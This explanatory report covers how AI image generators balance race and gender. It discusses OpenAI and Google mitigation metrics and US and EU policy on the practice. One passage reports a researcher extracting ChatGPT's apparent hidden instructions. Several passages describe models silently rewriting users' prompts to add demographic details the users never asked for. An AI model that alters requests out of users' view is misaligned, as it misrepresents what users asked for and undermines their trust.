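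OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the safety filters, which removed sexual and violent images from the training data, sometimes led the model to generate more pictures of men and fewer of women. OpenAI then corrected for this effect. It filtered DALL·E 3's training data less broadly, partly because the old filters had removed a disproportionate number of images of women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

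With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before generating images. *How ChatGPT has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (Conitzer and Leben, 2024) describes how Derek Leben got ChatGPT to reveal what appeared to be its instructions for doing this in December 2023. One instruction was to use "all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability", with Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White as examples. Because the list includes both "Caucasian" and "White", following it literally would produce one third white people and no East Asian people. Another instruction was that people in the same occupation should not all have the same gender or race. Conitzer and Leben report that OpenAI removed the rule about a month later.

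*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's API still rewrites image prompts automatically, but developers can read the new version in the "revised_prompt" field and check whether it adds demographic details. The article describes a 2024 complaint in which a developer asked for a child called Kate making pizza with friends, and the rewrite gave the children five different ethnic labels.

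Rewriting prompts can also frustrate users for reasons unrelated to diversity. Popular AI cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting removed 58% of its advantage. Added details may help when a request is vague, but they can only make a precise request less precise.

By March 2025, OpenAI was testing open and fixed prompts separately. Its GPT-4o generator was more accurate than DALL·E 3 on fixed prompts and more varied on open ones. For fixed prompts, such as "the founding fathers", OpenAI measured how often the people in the images had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. The programmer Simon Willison thought that Gemini's mistakes had inspired this test. For open prompts about one person, the share of white people fell from 90% with DALL·E 3 to 67% with GPT-4o, and the share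 of prompts that produced more than one race in 20 attempts rose from 52% to 85%.

OpenAI also said that the model should follow any attribute the user states, even when the result is historically inaccurate, such as a female pope. When the user states none, the model should rely on the context, and only then choose from a range of people. OpenAI said it wanted that range to eventually depend on the user's location.

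Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) similarly describes a goal of following every detail in the prompt while varying what the prompt leaves out. It reports the overall mix and also counts prompts whose images all fall in one category.

| Attribute | Homogeneous prompts, Imagen 2 | Homogeneous prompts, Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (two categories) | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| Skin tone (four categories) | 25.9% | 19.7% |
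| Age (under or over 30) | 36.2% | 25.9% |

The overall share of men changed much less, from 67% to 63%, so an audit that reported only this share would have missed most of the improvement. The count of homogeneous prompts, like OpenAI's similar count, depends on the number of images per prompt.

In a separate test, Google generated 100 images for each of 140 professions. The share of women rose from 30% with Imagen 2 to 36% with Imagen 3, and the share of people with the three lightest of ten skin tones fell from 71% to 59%. The share with the two darkest tones rose only from 0% to 0.3%. Among the women, 86% looked younger than 35, compared with 60% of the men. Google also looked for images that contradicted a group stated in the prompt or fixed by history. It concluded that the model behaved as users would expect, but gave no score.

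OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its September 2026 card for Images 2.5 give no scores for historical accuracy and no comparable demographic figures, so readers can't tell from them whether the 97% score or the gains in variety have lasted. The thinking mode in Images 2.0 can search the web before drawing, so in principle it could look up who took part in a historical event, much like Wan and colleagues' remedy.

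### What governments require

President Trump used the Gemini incident to justify an executive order he signed on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order criticizes an AI model for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology and counts the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of it.

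The order's binding part is much narrower and covers only large language models that federal agencies buy. It defines large language models as models that generate "natural-language responses". The models agencies buy must be ideologically neutral and truthful, which includes giving priority to historical accuracy. An image generator alone doesn't fit the definition, but the order tells the Office of Management and Budget to specify when agencies should consider applying the principles to other kinds of AI. A language model that rewrites image prompts might fit the definition, but the order doesn't address that case.

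The order gave the budget office 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to issue guidance. New contracts after that guidance must include the two principles, and a vendor that breaks them and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay to shut its system down. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in a policy database, lists the order as enacted and as applying mainly to government. Private companies can still balance their images however they like for other customers.

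The order also lets developers intentionally build ideological judgements into a model's outputs, but only if the user asked for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing such judgements, for example in the model's system prompt. A declared target would probably meet this requirement more easily than a hidden instruction, although disclosure wouldn't excuse an inaccurate picture of the Founding Fathers.

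Supporters see the order as a defence of accuracy. Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). A less heated argument is that public agencies shouldn't pay for tools that secretly change users' requests or misrepresent what happened. The survey by Richter and colleagues gives this view some support, since participants tended to prefer what they believed was real.

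The main objection is that the order's description of the problem doesn't distinguish open prompts from fixed ones. Balancing pictures of "a doctor" doesn't misrepresent any particular person, yet a cautious vendor might stop doing it to protect its federal contracts. Leaving a model alone doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since women made up a much smaller share of the doctors SDXL drew than of real doctors. Supporters of the order could accept this and still argue that the remedy is to match the real figures rather than impose equal shares.

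European proposals go in the opposite direction. Hacker and colleagues doubt that existing EU discrimination law covers most skewed but respectful images, and they proposed a legal minimum for inclusiveness. This minimum would apply to a generator's default output, while the American order targets adjustments to that output. A product could satisfy both by varying its images when a prompt is open, following stated attributes and historical facts, and publishing its rules, but only if American agencies accepted a disclosed balancing rule as neutral.
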